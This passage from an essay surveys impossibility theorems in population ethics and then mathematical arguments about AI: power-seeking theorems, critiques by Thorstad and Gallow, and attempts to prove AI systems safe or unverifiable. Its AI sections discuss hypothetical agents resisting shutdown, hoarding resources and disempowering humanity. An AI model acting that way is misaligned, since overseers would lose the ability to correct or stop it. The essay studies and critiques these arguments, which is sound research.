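Some philosophers reply that their subject has results as certain as any in mathematics, namely proofs that several attractive principles can't all be true. The standard examples come from population ethics, which compares possible populations that differ in size and in how well off people are. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* says of one such result, "We know this for sure".

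Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, considers rankings of populations that depend only on people's welfare. A life has positive welfare if it is worth living and negative welfare if it is worse than a neutral life. A good ranking, it seems, should meet six requirements:

1. Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
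2. Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
3. Priority: for some number q, adding q very happy people and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding q + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.
4. No Repugnant Conclusion: it is not the case that, for every population of very happy people, some population of lives barely worth living is better. (Derek Parfit gave this conclusion its name.)
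5. No Sadistic Conclusion: adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare.
6. No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: an equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

Arrhenius proves that no ranking meets all six requirements. The proof uses four levels of welfare at which life is barely worth living, with level 4 the highest. By requirement 4, there is a group A of very happy people that is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. The proof then compares five populations.

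1. A, q more very happy people and one person with slightly negative welfare
2. A and q + 1 people at level 4
3. A and a huge crowd at level 3
4. As many people as in population 3, all at level 2
5. As many people again, made up of A, q more very happy people and a huge crowd at level 1

Population 1 is at least as good as population 2 by Priority. Population 3 is better than population 4 by Dominance. If the crowd is large enough, population 4 is at least as good as population 5, because it is equal and has a higher average. Population 5 is at least as good as population 1, because it adds people with positive welfare where population 1 adds someone with negative welfare.

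Population 2 is also at least as good as population 3. A alone is at least as good as a large equal population at level 4, which is at least as good as population 3, whose average is lower, so A alone is at least as good as population 3. If population 2 were worse than population 3, it would also be worse than A alone, so adding the people at level 4 would be bad. By Addition, adding the larger crowd at level 3 would be at least as bad. Population 2 would then be at least as good as population 3, which contradicts the assumption that it is worse.

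Each population is therefore at least as good as the next, and one is strictly better than the next, so population 1 has to be better than itself.

The theorem rests on two assumptions besides the six requirements. The first is that "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Some philosophers would give up transitivity, though *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) notes that many consider this too radical. The second is that any two populations are comparable. Arrhenius acknowledges that the proof fails without this assumption, but doubts that someone who cares only about welfare has a good reason to call populations incomparable.

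Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves a stronger theorem that doesn't require every pair of populations to be comparable. It also replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with a condition that is harder to reject, roughly that some number of excellent lives is at least as good as some number of terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living. The theorem assumes that a finite series of small steps connects any two levels of welfare. Arrhenius thinks this assumption is harmless, but without it some rankings meet all the conditions, because they place some lives so far above others that no number of the lower ones can make up the difference. Related theorems about choices with uncertain outcomes don't need the assumption.

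The proofs are as open to human error as any others. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Teruji Thomas gives much shorter versions and corrects an apparent problem in the theorem Arrhenius favoured.

Arrhenius has therefore proved that anyone who accepts the assumptions must reject at least one of the requirements. The theorem is useful because people had hoped to find a ranking that met them all, but it does not establish which requirement to reject. Arrhenius finds the Repugnant Conclusion hard to accept, while some philosophers read the theorems as strong arguments for it.

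In the 2021 joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They disagree about why. Some distrust intuitions about very large numbers, and others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the conclusion to be well defined. They also report that Parfit, late in life, called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions seem implausible.

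The contradiction in Gödel's manuscript is an impossibility theorem too, since it shows that his axioms and definitions are inconsistent. Everyone knew what to change, because adding the missing clause didn't require giving up anything that anyone valued. In population ethics, every repair gives up something that seemed obviously right, so people still disagree after the theorem, but now about which requirement to drop.

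*Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* cautions that such theorems also don't automatically apply to what we ought to do, because they concern only which outcomes are better. They apply most directly to someone who has to write down a complete ranking, a point *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) makes about AI systems. No objective function, meaning a formula that scores every outcome, can satisfy all of Arrhenius's principles, so a designer who gives an AI system one has to decide which principle it will violate.

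## Theorems that say artificial agents tend to seek power

Another group of theorems describes what AI agents would tend to do, whatever their goals. The proofs are correct, but they are about a mathematical model. People sometimes cite them as proof that advanced AI systems would try to take power from humans, but that conclusion also depends on a heuristic argument from the model to real systems.

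### Useful for almost any goal

Imagine an agent that wants only to make paperclips. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it expects fewer paperclips if they do. It also has a reason to keep its goal and to gather money and materials. An agent with a different goal, such as calculating digits of π, would have the same reasons.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called such tendencies drives and argued that they would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is a means to something else. According to the thesis, agents with any of a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue the same few instrumental goals, such as survival, better reasoning and more resources. Later writers added power to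 the list.

Some goals are exceptions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the milk. The thesis therefore depends on how common such exceptions are, and Bostrom's informal argument gives no way to count them.

### Twenty-four reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to count them within a standard model of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model has four main parts.

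- A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment.
- A reward function gives each state a number, which is the reward for being there.
- A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state.
- An optimal policy earns at least as much reward as any other policy.

Suppose a robot can go to a garden, a library, a workshop or a shutdown state. It stays wherever it goes and collects that state's reward at every step. If the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, in any order, the optimal policy is to go to the state with reward 3.

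There are infinitely many reward functions, so we need to define "most" of them. Turner and colleagues start from any one reward function and consider its permutations, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. Here are three of them.

| Shutdown | Garden | Library | Workshop | Optimal choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Garden |
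| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Workshop |

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 permutations. The shutdown state has the highest reward in 6 of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18, or three quarters. The count is the same for any four different rewards.

We can also see this without listing all 24 permutations. If a permutation makes shutdown optimal, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the garden makes the garden optimal. Different permutations remain different after the swap, so at least as many permutations favour the garden as favour shutdown. The proofs of the general theorems use the same kind of swap.

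Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two end states has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. Power in this sense means being able to achieve many different goals and need not involve power over anybody.

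### The general theorem and its symmetry condition

The main theorem is about agents that care only about their long-run average reward. A long-run outcome is a pattern the agent can settle into, such as staying in one state or alternating between two. The theorem compares two sets of these outcomes, which we can call the large set and the small set.

The theorem's symmetry condition requires the large set to contain a copy of the small one, meaning that swapping certain pairs of states turns every outcome in the small set into an outcome in the large set. The outcomes in these two sets must also share no states with any other outcome that could be best for some reward function. If both requirements hold, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the large set as favour the small one.

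It follows that an agent tends not to end up in the shutdown state if it can reach at least one other state and stay there. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*, treating death as shutdown. A player about to meet a ghost can die at once or go on to thousands of other outcomes, so survival is the better choice under most permutations. This holds even though most reward functions are nothing like the game's real scoring.

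The conclusion can fail without the symmetry condition. Suppose the robot can either shut down or go through a door that leads at random to the garden or the workshop. There are still more places beyond the door, but the robot can't choose between them, so going through is optimal only if their average reward is higher than the reward for shutting down. If the three rewards are 0, 1 and 10, going through the door is optimal for four of the six permutations. If they are 0, 9 and 10, shutting down is optimal for four of the six, so there is no general tendency either way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness like this can make their condition hard to satisfy.

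The theorem is also about where agents end up, which doesn't always determine their next step. For example, a robot on a one-way street with four stops, the last of which is shutdown, keeps all its options open by waiting at the first stop. But the first stop has the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 permutations of the rewards, so in the other 18 the robot should move on and give up an option. An optimal agent can therefore avoid shutdown in most permutations while also giving up power, in the formal sense, in most of them.

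Nothing in the theorem makes shutdown special. By the same reasoning, the robot tends not to end up in the garden, which is also one place out of four. Shutdown looks different because we group the other three places together as "staying on".

### Four modelling assumptions

Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. To reach that conclusion from the theorem, we need several modelling assumptions, which are claims that the mathematical model matches the real systems it is meant to describe.

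1. Agents follow optimal policies. In complicated environments, as Turner and colleagues note, even policies that outperform humans are rarely optimal.
2. Agents see the complete state of the world. Real systems see only part of it, such as a camera image or the text of a conversation.
3. Each permutation of the rewards deserves equal weight. Developers choose rewards on purpose, so some permutations are much more likely than others.
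4. Avoiding shutdown can stand in for taking power from people. The model has no theorem connecting the two.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge the last gap. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but write that they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, power-seeking policies disempower others. On the third assumption, they grant that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suggest it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

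We could make the argument valid by adding all four assumptions as premises, but as with the Goldbach search, the doubt would then be about those premises. Proving the theorem more carefully would not make them any more likely to be true.

### Thorstad's five challenges

The philosopher David Thorstad begins his criticism by separating three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The third, which an argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

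Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to arguments that use theorems of this kind.

1. Premise shifting: the theorems establish claims about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs a claim about disempowering humanity.
2. The wise fool: the arguments treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity, but use models too simple to capture even human thought.
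3. Designer neutrality: the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, when we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make.
4. Threat durability: a danger that designers could easily remove is not much of a threat.
5. Amorality: the models leave out moral understanding and motivation, which might keep an agent from doing harm.

The charge of premise shifting seems correct, and Turner and colleagues' own cautions support it. The wise fool challenge is weaker. The model describes a choice and the rewards for each option but doesn't limit how cleverly the agent thinks, so a very sophisticated agent could still follow an optimal policy.

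Thorstad illustrates threat durability with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that replaces the shutdown state. The agent can move between these states but can never leave the network. In the robot example, nine sheep-counting states and the three other places make twelve possible end states. If all the rewards differ, a sheep-counting state now has the highest reward in three quarters of the permutations. Yet a robot in Dreamland is no more useful or dangerous to anyone outside than it would be if it had shut down.

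A defender of the theorem faces a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do, which also undermines the original conclusion about shutdown. A defender could reply that we should count only differences that matter for the goals agents really have. That is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't identify those differences.

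Thorstad returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, which keeps premise shifting and threat durability and adds a third challenge, that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so if it values shutdown most, it will shut down, even if most permutations of its values favour something else. The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have had those values instead.

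One of Thorstad's examples has the same structure as the robot's choice. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping her is the best option in 6 of the 24 permutations of these values, and a crime is best in the other three quarters. That does not make Thorstad likely to become a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign him these values at random.

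This is a good objection to treating the permutations as equally likely. Whether it should reassure us about AI depends on how reliably training produces the intended values. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. It also came to value collecting keys for their own sake and, where keys were plentiful, ignored the chests. He thinks that such examples involve very simple systems and that broader training makes such mistakes less likely.

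Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand why such a plan is wrong, but much weaker evidence about what they would do as agents pursuing a goal. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad accepts that somebody could argue that superintelligent agents would lack moral motivation, but says this claim needs its own argument.

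Thorstad makes similar criticisms of a 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which does concern resources. Their agent divides the universe into regions and gives each one a weight. It drains a region whenever it can gain more value elsewhere than it loses there. If it gives our region a weight of 1 and another region a weight of 2, it will use up a unit of our resources to restore a unit there. But if our region has the largest weight, the agent moves resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that even then the agent would rearrange our region to suit its own preferences, which are unlikely to match ours. Thorstad grants that this claim is important but points out that the theorem doesn't establish it.

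### Goals drawn at random

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should treat a superintelligent agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a score for how much the agent likes it, and knowing one score doesn't help us predict the others. The scores are also distributed symmetrically around a common average, so we don't expect the agent to prefer any particular world.

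Even on these assumptions, most of Bostrom's list does not follow. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. For example, the robot is equally likely to prefer the random door or shutdown over all the desires Gallow allows, even though most permutations favour the door for some sets of rewards and shutdown for others.

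Gallow finds three biases. Agents tend to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve their desires and acts that give them more choices later. The first bias can be small. In an example with three acts, the agent chooses the least chancy one about 38% of the time and the other two about 33% and 29% of the time. The third bias is close to Turner and colleagues' result. But Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or power. Survival often brings more choices, but a very disruptive agent's survival may also leave more to chance than its death.

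Other philosophers question the reasoning behind the informal thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rational agents don't have to preserve their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to pursue any goal it still has. If they are right, one item on Bostrom's list and one of Gallow's three biases are in doubt. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the dangerous version of the thesis.

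The weakest part of Gallow's model is its assumption that the scores an agent gives to different outcomes are unrelated. An agent with random desires is as likely to prefer 1,000 paperclips to 1,001 as the other way round. People rarely give AI systems goals like this. Someone who asks an agent to earn money or prove theorems usually wants more rather than less, and resources often help. Gallow's result may therefore understate how common power-seeking would be. But this objection depends on a claim about which goals AI systems will have, and that claim needs separate evidence because a theorem about every possible goal can't support it.

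### Agents that are not optimal

One defence of the assumption of optimality is that capable agents would have to come close to it. Coherence theorems, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a score. An agent that breaks the axioms can lose out. If it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each preferred swap, a trader can take all its money. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would be driven to represent their goals as utility functions. Critics reply that an agent can avoid such losses without satisfying every axiom. An agent with no settled preference between some options can refuse any swap that would leave it with something worse than an option it has already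 given up. They also point out that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can score entire histories of the world, because it can give the top score to whatever the agent does. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales as doubting that advanced AI agents would maximise expected utility. Here too the proofs are correct, and the disagreement is about whether real agents satisfy the axioms and whether the conclusion is informative if they do.

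Another answer is to drop the assumption that agents are optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves similar results without it. The paper requires only that the agent's decision-making be retargetable, meaning that changing an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, in a certain way redirects the agent from one set of outcomes to another.

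They explain the idea with a simplified *Pac-Man* in which the player dies, eats a cherry or eats an apple. An agent that maximises reward survives under four of the six permutations. An agent that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if it reads 1 survives under five of the six settings, though it isn't maximising anything. An agent that dies whatever the setting is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

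The theorem also gives a stronger guarantee than "at least as many". Suppose that n changes each redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another, and that no two of them ever produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. In the robot example, we can swap the reward of shutdown with that of the garden, the library or the workshop. These three swaps give n = 3, which explains the figure of three quarters.

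The result no longer requires agents to act optimally or to have a complete view of the world. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult Atari game, and argue that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable and so have stronger tendencies to seek power. They call the extension to advanced agents in the real world speculative.

The remaining assumptions are as doubtful as before. The theorem still counts settings regardless of which ones developers would choose, and it still includes no result about disempowering people. Its notion of seeking power is also very broad. An agent that picks an outcome completely at random isn't seeking anything, but it counts as retargetable because it survives two times in three.

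Counting settings can mislead when somebody is choosing them carefully. Most combinations won't open a safe, but its owner opens it on the first try. Whether developers are in the owner's position depends on how well they can predict and control the goals that training produces, which is an empirical question. If they are partly guessing, the number of bad settings matters. Developers might also build a system that, like the agent that always dies, would not avoid shutdown whatever other task they gave it. Whether training can reliably produce such a system is also an empirical question.

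After the 2022 paper, Turner became more critical of the original model and called optimal policies a misleading frame for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One problem is that the theorem treats reward as the agent's goal. In training, reward is a signal for adjusting a neural network, and the network may learn to pursue something else. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) went further and saw no good evidence that future language models would pose an existential risk on their own, without a prompt to carry out some large task. He still worried about risks including states misusing AI and people instructing AI agents to carry out large projects. He had changed his mind about how well the model fits real AI systems, which the proofs had never established, and had not found a mistake in the proofs themselves.

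## Attempts to prove that an AI system is safe, or that no such proof can exist

The power-seeking theorems describe what agents tend to do across many possible goals. A developer about to release an AI system would rather have a proof that the system itself will never do certain harmful things. Some researchers are working toward such proofs, while several recent papers claim to prove that no such proof can exist. One of those papers, like some earlier work, builds on an argument that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936.

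### A program that waits for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture

A short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, check whether each is the sum of two primes, and delete every file on the computer if it finds one that isn't. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a reader can understand every line and still not know whether it is safe.

Now suppose somebody wrote a judge, a program that can always correctly determine whether any given program will ever delete files. The judge would settle Goldbach's conjecture, so it seems unlikely to exist, but that doesn't prove it can't. The proof uses a program that runs the judge on its own text and then does the opposite of what the judge predicts. It deletes files if the judge outputs "safe" and stops without deleting any if the judge outputs "unsafe". The judge is wrong either way, so no program can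 judge all programs correctly. The best-known result of this kind is about the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The proof turns any such judge into a solution of the halting problem. For example, given a program P, write a new program that runs P and deletes the files once P has stopped. The new program is unsafe exactly when P stops, so a judge of safety could tell us whether P stops. (Questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, are not affected.)

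Any general method must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer, but we can still prove particular programs safe. The Goldbach program is safe if we make it stop at 4 × 10¹⁸, because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no exceptions up to that point. It is also safe if we run it inside another program that blocks every request to delete a file, and we can prove that without knowing anything about primes. A verifier can return "don't know", and a developer can then redesign the program until it passes.

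A few programs may be safe without our being able to prove it. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in the axioms of set theory and delete files if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms can't prove that it is. Engineers have no need to write programs like this, though.

The usual example of a useful program with a proof is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues used Isabelle to prove that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. The proof is about 200,000 lines long. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 and other verified components later withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter, in an American military research programme. The original proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked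 correctly, and didn't cover what an attacker might learn by timing the system.

The designers of seL4 wrote it so that they could prove things about it. Proving anything about a neural network is much harder, because nobody writes the millions or billions of numbers inside it. This is a serious practical problem, but it is unrelated to Rice's theorem.

### Papers that claim to prove safety impossible

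In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) represents an AI system as an arbitrary program. The main theorem is that no algorithm can judge the safety of all such systems if it must never approve an unsafe one, never reject a safe one and always finish in a reasonable time. For unlimited inputs, this follows from Rice's theorem.

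Gumbau Mezquita argues that the problem remains even if we consider only finite computers. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the logical statements that are true of every finite structure, so no single method covers all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can settle the matter for any one fixed finite system, though in the worst case it would take far too long. These claims are correct, and they concern methods that have to work for every system.

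Gumbau Mezquita overreaches in concluding that, among systems that rewrite themselves, only one that has stopped changing what it computes can be certified to stay safe. The theorem shows only that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next version will be as safe as the current one.

That doesn't follow, as a small example shows. Let "safe" mean that a program always gives an answer. Suppose a program that gives the same answer to the inputs 0 and 1 modifies itself by adding 1 to every answer, and any other program modifies itself so that it never answers anything. This rule makes some safe programs unsafe, and it meets all the theorem's conditions. But a program that answers 0 to everything becomes one that answers 1 to everything, then 2, and so on. It never stops changing, and every version is provably safe. Gumbau Mezquita is still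 right that a certificate for today's version of an AI system doesn't automatically cover tomorrow's.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, gives five arguments that safe and highly capable AI is impossible. The paper assumes that capable systems are flexible enough to fit any pattern on a large finite set of inputs, and that a safe system must avoid catastrophic harm on every possible input. According to one theorem, safe systems have measure zero among all possible systems, so a system picked at random would have no chance of being safe. But members of a measure-zero set can be easy to find, as whole numbers are among the real numbers. Developers don't pick systems at random, so the theorem doesn't show that they can't reach a safe one.

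Another of Yao's theorems is that checking safety is coNP-complete. Roughly, one harmful input is enough to prove a system unsafe, but nobody knows a fast method that can always show that no harmful input exists. The theorem is about the hardest cases, and chip designers routinely solve large problems of the same type, partly because they design chips to be easier to check.

Yao (2025) goes further in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, arguing that any network able to approximate every continuous function must be full of "catastrophes", points where a small change in the input may cause a large change in behaviour. For the most common kind of network, Yao places them wherever the function changes slope. But the function max(0, x) changes slope at 0, and near 0 its output never changes by more than its input does. Even a real jump can be harmless, as when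 a thermostat turns the heating off at 20 degrees. Several of the proofs are only sketches, and one step relies on the observation that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can fool real networks. That observation is correct, and the problem is stubborn, but a proof that a network is sensitive doesn't show that it will harm anyone.

### The cost of agreement and a proof about shutdown

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proves a limit on alignment but does not claim that alignment is impossible. The paper models alignment as a group of agents, some human and some artificial, exchanging messages about separate tasks. For each task, they must bring their estimates of some quantity, such as how good the result would be, within a small distance of each other with high probability. The agents are cooperative and rational and have unlimited computing power,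 so if agreement is hard for them, it should be at least as hard in practice.

The argument for the limit starts with one agent holding a number that the other knows nothing about. Each bit it sends can at best halve the range of possibilities, so the two need at least 9 bits to agree within 0.001 with 99% reliability. A million unrelated tasks therefore need at least 9 million bits, which is only about a megabyte. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if there is a separate task for, say, every situation that 100 bits can describe. Nayebi advises aligning AI systems to a small number of objectives.

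Nayebi also multiplies the number of bits needed by the number of pairs of agents, which seems to be a mistake. With 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs, which would mean about 4.5 million bits per task. In the proof's own example, each agent holds a number and they have to agree on the total. Each agent could send a 20-bit approximation of its number to a coordinator, who could send each of them a 20-bit approximation of the total, for about 40,000 bits in all. Correcting this step would not change how the number of bits grows with the number of tasks, which matters more for Nayebi's advice.

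A second paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), proposes such a small set of objectives. Its goal is corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent adds up five scores, weighted so that safety counts for more than the task.

| Score | Range | Example weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks before acting | −1 to 1 | 100 |
| Keeps the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 40 |
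| Tells the truth | −1 to 1 | 30 |
| Avoids irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 25 |
| Does the task well | −10 to 10 | 1 |

With these weights, the agent loses 200 points if it acts without permission. The most it could gain on the other four scores is 40 + 60 + 25 + 20 = 145 points, so it always asks first. The single-step theorem is correct but unsurprising, because the designer chose the weights to make it true. The hard part is training a system that maximises these scores, and Nayebi says this problem remains.

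The theorem for many steps allows for errors in the scores and in the agent's planning, but it covers very few agents. It uses a discount factor γ, so a reward one step later counts only γ times as much as a reward now. The theorem requires one of the safety margins in the proof to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. That margin is smaller than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight, so γ must be below 1/9. Researchers often train agents with γ around 0.99. Even when γ is below 1/9, the theorem's upper limit on the chance of misbehaviour over ten steps is more than 400 million times the size of the errors relative to the safety margins. The limit therefore exceeds 100%, and gives no guarantee, unless the errors are minute.

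Nayebi also uses the halting problem to show that no method can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever misbehave. But Nayebi claims that, for a limited number of steps, a fast randomized test can decide whether the chance of misbehaviour is exactly zero. This is hard to believe. Suppose an agent guesses the solution to a puzzle at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right. Its chance of misbehaving is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so the test could be used to determine quickly whether a puzzle has a solution. Few experts think that such a test exists for every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and Yao's result on the difficulty of checking safety is another reason to doubt Nayebi's claim. Running an agent many times can show that misbehaviour is uncommon, but not that it is impossible.

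### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out the most ambitious proposal for proving that an AI system is safe. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or that its chance of failing is below some limit.

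For example, a warehouse robot might move at 1.5 metres per second and detect a person standing 1 metre away. Its specification is that it never touches anyone. In the world model, the robot reacts within 0.2 seconds and its brakes slow it by at least 3 metres per second every second. It travels at most 0.3 metres before it reacts and 0.375 metres while it brakes, so it stops within 0.675 metres, before it reaches the person. This is a proof, so no new fact can overturn it while its premises hold.

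On a wet floor the brakes might slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second. It would then need 1.425 metres to stop and would hit the person. The arithmetic is still right, but the modelling assumption about the brakes is false. The specification can also be inadequate, since a robot that never touches anyone can still endanger people by blocking a fire exit.

Engineers can make the proof cover more situations by assuming only the weaker braking in the model and limiting the robot to 1 metre per second. The robot then stops within 0.7 metres even on the wet floor, but it moves more slowly. Ammann also describes systems with a monitor that checks whether the world still matches the model, and a backup controller that can take over if it doesn't. The proof then has to cover the main controller, the monitor and the backup together.

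In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objected that this approach can't deal with the threats people worry about most. Dickson's main points were these:

- Proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, and only approximate ones about physical things.
- The worst threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would need a detailed model of the human body.
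- Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.
- AI is unlikely to improve such models much until it is already dangerous.
- A proof about a physical machine is no use to someone who can't inspect the machine, because it may not match its description.

Defenders can accept the first point, since the proposal's guarantees are explicitly relative to a model. On the second and third, they can reply that a proof doesn't need a complete simulation. The robot's engineers needed only a lower limit on the braking, so they didn't model the friction of every floor tile. This is a good answer for robots and power grids, where engineers already know which quantities matter. It is much weaker for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because nobody knows a comparable limit on what a conversation can lead to.

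The fourth objection now holds only in part. AI systems can write very long proofs, which removes one obstacle, but a proof of a theorem about primes doesn't help anyone model a human body. The last objection still seems right, because sensors that detect tampering would help, but someone would have to trust the sensors.

### What researchers have verified so far

Suppose a program has to verify that a neural network's output is at most 1.5. The network takes a number x between 0 and 1, calculates max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x), and adds the two, so its output is always 1. A basic verifier bounds each part separately. Both parts lie between 0 and 1, so it can establish only that the output is at most 2, and it can't yet approve the network.

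A verifier can succeed by splitting the inputs at 0.5. For the lower half, the first part is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1. For the upper half, the first part is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5, so the output is at most 1.5 in both cases. This method never approves a network that breaks the specification, but a large network may need too many splits to compute.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental neural networks for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons. Later tools handle much larger networks, mostly to prove that small changes to a picture don't change how the network classifies it. These properties are easy to define formally, but there is no agreed formal definition of deceiving a user, so for a large language model, specifying what to prove is as much of an obstacle as the model's size.

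Ammann suggests using certificates where a direct proof isn't feasible. A certificate is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, so an untrusted AI system can search for one. For example, suppose a controller at least halves a power grid's deviation from its correct frequency every second. The square of the deviation is then a certificate that the grid can't drift away from that frequency, because it falls to a quarter or less each second. For complicated systems, researchers train a second neural network to find a quantity that always shrinks like this, and a verifier checks that it does.

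The largest public effort of this kind is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that it was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify what the AI does.

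The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that there was little point in paying for specialised ones. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for specialised models into tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes this change, too, to the speed of AI progress. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

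Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He also expects AI developers to use the tools for training, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. A proof checker can still be cheated, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed.

These goals are worthwhile, but they differ somewhat from the original one. A verified firewall is safe whichever AI system wrote it, but the proof doesn't cover what that system might do elsewhere. Ammann also acknowledges that as proofs grow, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people have to review these with particular care.

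### How much certainty a safety argument needs

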